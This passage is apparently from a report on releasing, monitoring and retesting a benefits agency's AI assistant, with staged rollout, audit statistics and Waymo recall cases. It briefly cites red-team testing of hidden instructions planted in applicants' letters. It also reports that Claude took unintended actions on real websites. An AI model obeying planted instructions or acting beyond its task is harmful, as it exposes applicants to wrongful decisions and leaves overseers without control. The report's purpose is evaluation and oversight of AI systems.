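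OMB's footnote covers the extreme case, in which the AI is itself the safeguard. If an agency switches off such a system because it sometimes acts needlessly, the agency has to know what else will prevent the harm. If nothing else will, it should build a second safeguard before it adds a stop button to the first.

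## Release decisions, monitoring and retesting after changes

When testing ends, the benefits agency has an error rate, a catch rate, a log of attacks and the times from its stop drills. It then decides at a release gate whether the assistant may influence real decisions. The assistant may pass the gate only if the evidence required by the plan exists and a named person accepts the remaining risk.

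### The evidence file and the safety case

The evidence file contains the hazards and the tier, the plan with its original thresholds, the outside reviewer's comments, and all test results, including those for versions that failed. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard has separate clauses for such a file, for evaluating the overall residual risk and for a final review. One page is enough for the meeting tool's file, but the assistant's could run to thousands of pages, more than the head of the agency will read.

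A safety case makes the file usable by setting out a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Here the main claim might be that when caseworkers use version 3.2 on new applications, the agency will wrongly refuse at most one applicant per 1,000 applications. Several smaller claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
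|---|---|---|
| Final decisions stay within the limit | 9 wrongful refusals in 19,400 old applications, where the plan allowed 12 | New applications differ from old ones |
| Caseworkers catch most errors | They corrected 210 of 300 planted errors | They relax after months of good recommendations |
| Hidden instructions in letters don't work | No success in 50,000 attempts | Somebody finds a better method |
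| Staff can stop the assistant quickly | Four drills and 299 nightly tests | Nobody notices the fault |

A reviewer should spend most of their time on the last column. Writing out the argument also exposes gaps that a list of results would hide. For example, if caseworkers took the catch-rate test only in the mornings, the results don't support a claim about whole working days.

Safety cases have long been common in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, but a bad one can give false comfort. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious design flaws. The agency could guard against this by paying someone outside the project to write a short case against release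 for the head to read before signing.

The head can release the assistant, restrict it, send it back for repair or abandon it. If the assistant fails only the limit for people with handwritten letters, the agency could restrict it to typed files. If the supplier can explain a failure, it can repair the assistant and try again on unseen cases. Abandoning the assistant makes sense if a second reading by a caseworker would prevent more wrongful refusals for the same money. If managers suggest releasing the assistant now and fixing it later, the head should agree only with limits on its use and a deadline for the repair.

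The signed decision should name the version, the permitted uses and the offices, and it should expire after a year. The assistant's owner then has to show that it should continue, whereas without an end date anyone with doubts would have to persuade the agency to stop.

### Fifteen errors when the plan allows twelve

By the time the test results arrive, the agency has paid the supplier, booked the training and perhaps promised the savings to the finance ministry. Suppose the test finds 15 wrongful refusals in 19,400 applications, or 0.77 per 1,000. That is below the limit of one per 1,000, so a manager could reasonably ask why the assistant failed.

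It failed because the plan allows for the possibility of passing by luck. An assistant exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of producing 12 or fewer wrongful refusals in this test, and a 19% chance of producing 15 or fewer. Raising the threshold from 12 to 15 would nearly quadruple the chance of releasing such an assistant.

The team could also ask the experts to look again at the 15 cases. If the experts reverse one in five of those judgments, the count falls to 12 and the assistant passes. But a second look at the refusals they had accepted might add errors, and a team that wants to launch has little reason to suggest one. A fair recheck would cover a random sample of both groups.

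The agency can make such changes visible by registering its criteria before the test, either by publishing them or giving the auditor a dated copy. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The registered criteria should include the threshold, the number of cases and attempts, the definition of a wrongful refusal, and the permitted reasons for excluding a case. The head can still overrule a failed test, but only with the original threshold shown next to the result.

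Registration doesn't prevent a lenient threshold or a forgotten hazard. If a criterion turns out to be wrong, for instance because the law changed during the test, the agency should correct it and test again on new cases.

### Three steps to full use

Even a good test uses old files and a limited number of caseworkers, so the agency should release the assistant in steps.

| Step | What happens | Condition |
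|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The assistant reads all 800 applications a day for ten working days, but caseworkers don't see its recommendations | To move on: at most 12 wrong refusal recommendations in 8,000 applications, and at most 15% referred |
| Limited release | One office uses it on 40 applications a day for 75 working days | To move on: at most 3 wrongful refusals in 3,000 applications, and at most 15% referred |
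| Full use | All offices use it | To continue: the audit alarm described below stays silent, and at most 15% referred |

Shadow running tests the assistant on current applications without affecting anyone. Its pass condition is based on an error rate of 0.25%, the highest that would meet the limit if caseworkers caught only 60% of the errors. An assistant with that error rate has a 4% chance of passing, and one with half that rate has a 79% chance. Experts must check about 3,200 recommended refusals. They can start with the files that caseworkers approved independently, where errors are easiest to find, and stop if they find a thirteenth error.

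Shadow running can't show how the recommendations affect caseworkers, so the limited release measures wrongful refusals in final decisions. An assistant at half the limit has a 93% chance of passing this step, but one exactly at the limit still has a 65% chance, so the step can't replace the larger test before release. It can reveal that live conditions have made the assistant much worse, because an assistant at three times the limit has only a 2% chance of passing.

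Starting in one office also limits the harm. If the assistant unexpectedly led to five wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications, 15 people would be wrongly refused during the 75 days in one office, compared with 300 if every office had started at once. However, a single office receives letters mainly from local hospitals, so the agency should choose an office with a varied intake or add a second one.

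### Random audits and a running alarm

Staff can easily miss a slow decline in an AI system's performance. According to *AEGIS*, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) adverse event database can't capture the gradual decline of an AI medical device, because it isn't a reportable event. Wrongful refusals are also easy to miss, since each one looks like an ordinary mistake. OMB requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in the AI, its data or its context of use, but lets agencies choose the method.

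The most direct method is to audit a random sample of finished applications. Experts re-decide those that ended in refusal and count the rest as correct for this purpose. The plan's monthly sample would work better if the agency spread it over every working day and kept a running score, which statisticians call a cumulative sum or CUSUM:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *w*ₙ).

Here *S*ₙ is the score after *n* audited applications, starting from zero, and *w*ₙ is the weight of the latest one. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, the weights compare how likely each result is at the two rates:

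- wrongful refusal: *w* = ln(0.003 ÷ 0.001) = +1.099
- any other result: *w* = ln(0.997 ÷ 0.999) = −0.0020

Each wrongful refusal raises the score by 1.099, and about 548 other results bring it back to zero. At the old rate of 0.1%, wrongful refusals are 1,000 applications apart on average, so the score usually returns to zero between them. At 0.3%, they are about 333 apart. If they were evenly spaced, each would leave the score about 0.43 higher than the one before: 1.10, 1.53, 1.97, 2.40, 2.83 and 3.27. An alarm set at 3 would sound at the sixth wrongful refusal, after about 2,000 audited applications.

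Real errors come irregularly, so the time to detection varies. At the higher error rate, the alarm sounds after about 1,900 audited applications on average. If the rate stays at 0.1%, it gives a false alarm about once every 27,000 audited applications. Setting the alarm threshold at 4 would reduce false alarms to about one in 81,000, but detection would take about 2,600 applications.

The more applications the agency audits each day, the fewer people it wrongly refuses before the alarm. With 100 audits a day, the alarm takes about 19 working days, during which the agency wrongly refuses about 46 people. With 20 a day, it takes 95 working days, and the agency wrongly refuses about 228 people. Experts have to read about 40 of every 100 audited applications, so the faster alarm needs several full-time experts. That seems a reasonable cost for a system that handles 200,000 applications a year.

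Appeals are a cheaper source of evidence, but they arrive late. OMB requires that people affected by high-impact AI get timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Suppose one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals, and a decision takes four months. A rise in the wrongful refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.3% would add about one appeal every six working days. If the agency normally receives 16 appeals a day, nobody would notice the increase in the totals. Staff should still read appeals and complaints, because an applicant may report a fault that nobody thought to measure, such as another person's diagnosis in the decision letter.

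Changes in the inputs can give a much earlier warning. Suppose the wrongful-refusal rate is 0.05% for typed letters and 0.5% for handwritten ones. If handwritten letters rise from 5% to 20% of files, the overall rate goes from 0.07% to 0.14%, even though the software hasn't changed. A count of handwritten letters at the scanner would show a jump from 40 to 160 on the first day. This shift doesn't prove that errors have increased, so the right response is to audit more of the files with handwritten letters immediately.

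### Waymo's freeway repairs

A fault in Waymo's driverless taxis appeared in operation and returned after a repair. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee imposed restrictions again the next day, but Waymo did not decide to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles until 8 June.

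In the May incidents, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A test that presents one hazard at a time could easily miss such a conflict. An earlier fault may have had a similar cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses.

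Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The update helped cars recognise construction zones and slow down in them, but the recall report gives no test results for it. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes recall documents that list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November.

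Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market.

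Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned police and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision and that Waymo had already completed the software update. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. In late November, Waymo was still working on a fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. Rivers compares this with a recall in May, when the company also restricted its cars. According to NHTSA (2026), the May recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them drive into standing water.

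A period without incidents suggests that a repair worked only if it is too long to be likely by chance. The 13 spring incidents fell on three days within 38 days. If such days came at random at the same rate, then without any repair there would be about a one-in-three chance of going two weeks without an incident and about a 5% chance of going 38 days. This estimate is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the period when the incidents occurred. The benefits agency can use the same method to decide how long to keep a repaired assistant in limited release.

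Waymo's school bus repair also needs a second look. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations the regulator is now examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair.

None of the closed-lane incidents involved a collision or injury, and Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That overall record doesn't show how well the cars handle closed lanes. California wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before Waymo resumes freeway service. Only freeway driving has gone back to an earlier stage, with specialists behind the wheel during tests, while Waymo's street service continues.

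The benefits agency should treat any restart after a serious fault as a new release. OpenAI's pause in September lasted until the company had fixed the gap in its network. The agency should also test the repair on new cases and restart in one office.

### What should trigger a retest

OMB defines a "significant modification" as an update to the AI, or to the conditions in which people use it, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies must plan how to reassess a system after one. The definition is sensible, but an agency often cannot tell whether a change is significant without testing it, so it can set a minimum retest for each kind of event. The figures below are examples.

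| Trigger | High tier: benefits assistant | Middle tier: chatbot that explains benefit rules | Low tier: meeting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version from the supplier | All pre-release tests, then shadow running and limited release | The full question set and the automated attacks | Twenty summaries |
| Changed prompt or tool | Regression tests, a comparison of both versions on 3,000 files, and attacks on the changed part | Regression tests and 300 questions | Five summaries |
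| New user group | 998 cases from that group, a trial with its caseworkers if they are new too, and a check of the tier | 299 questions from that group | A check of the tier |
| Incident | The failure and its variants, all tests of the repaired part, and limited release | The failure, its variants and the regression tests | The failure |
| A year without changes | New cases, a catch-rate test and a stop drill | 300 new questions | The owner confirms the use |

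Prompts need special care because anyone with access can change one in a minute. If somebody adds "be strict about missing documents" to its instructions, the assistant may start refusing people whose doctors are slow to reply.

Comparing two versions takes much less work than a full test. The agency runs 3,000 old files through both, and experts read only the files that get different recommendations. If the versions differ on 60 files, the experts read those 60 instead of about 1,200 refusals. The agency should also run the old version twice to check whether some recommendations change by chance. This method can't find errors that both versions make, so the agency still needs the full test.

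### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Testing every update from scratch can discourage improvement. In Europe, the cost of a new assessment often leads medical device manufacturers to sell an AI model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The FDA offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

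FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance. In a webinar on an earlier version, Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025) explained the three parts of a change control plan. The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and install the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all changes together.

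One of their examples is an imaging system that doctors use with a particular drug to highlight possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster if accuracy stays above a set level. Retraining makes the software 20% faster, and it performs as well as before in the specified tests, so the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application. The manufacturer then wants to use the software with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't mention this change, which could significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer must submit a new application.

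The makers of Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease, have updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Fixed targets guard against the gradual decline that can occur when each version is compared only with the last. If the benefits agency let every update add 0.01 percentage points to the wrongful-refusal rate, ten updates could raise it from 0.05% to 0.15%, past the limit, even though each update had passed its own comparison.

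These plans cover only changes the manufacturer foresaw, which limits their value for fast-moving technology. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes a provider defines during the first conformity assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how much detail the definition needs. A provider could try to describe its changes so broadly that almost any change would fit.

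The benefits agency can write a narrow plan for updates into its contract. For example, the supplier could release an update that lets the scanner read a new hospital's forms if the update passes the regression tests and makes no more errors than the original version on 1,000 labelled pages. Switching to a new language model, or allowing the system to recommend refusal in a new type of case, would need a full release decision.

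### Can periodic testing keep up?

Suppose the supplier produces a new version every two weeks. The agency can't repeat a 60-day red-team exercise and a test on 19,400 applications for all 26 versions each year. An annual test would be feasible, but by the end of the year its results would describe a version the supplier had replaced months earlier.

The agency can keep up if it controls when a version reaches its caseworkers. It could skip most updates, adopt two a year after full tests, and use the change plan for small improvements in between. But a frozen version lacks recent security repairs. For an urgent repair, the agency could run the regression tests and version comparison within a day, install the repair, and complete the remaining tests within a month, auditing more cases in the meantime.

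Some online services change without notice. The agency can detect many such changes by running the same 200 files every night. If a new version changes the recommendation on 1% of files, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 recommendations will change. The supplier may learn these files from its logs, so the agency should use them only to detect changes, not to measure accuracy.

If the supplier won't keep a version unchanged for long enough to test it, the agency shouldn't use the product for a high-tier task. The agency can accept automatic updates to the meeting tool, because the chairs would soon notice a decline in quality.

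### Reporting deadlines, new tiers and retirement

New York and California have set deadlines for developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that large developers will have 72 hours under New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and have 15 days under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

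The benefits agency isn't such a developer, and a series of wrongful refusals would probably not count as a critical incident under either law. The agency therefore needs a reporting deadline in its contract. The assistant handles up to 2,400 applications in 72 hours and about 8,800 in 15 days, so the supplier should send a short warning within 24 hours and a full explanation later. A reporting deadline doesn't help until someone finds the incident, and Anthropic was slow to discover that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on quality management, has clauses on monitoring, changes and reporting serious incidents.

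An incident or a new use may also show that the original tier was too low. If managers began citing the meeting tool's summaries in disciplinary hearings, a misattributed remark could get someone fired. That use would have to be assigned a higher tier before it continued. The benefits assistant would need a new release decision if the agency wanted it to refuse claims without a caseworker, because the safety case relies on caseworkers to catch errors. Moving a system to a lower tier should require new evidence that the possible harm has shrunk, not just an approaching deadline like the one for US agencies in April 2026.

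The agency should retire the assistant if repeated repairs fail, if another process does better, or if the supplier stops supporting the tested version. It can reverse the release by withdrawing the assistant from one office at a time while it hires or moves caseworkers. The agency's records for appeals should show which version produced each recommendation. Staff should also cancel the assistant's passwords and its connections to hospitals, because a forgotten copy could still open medical records after monitoring ends.
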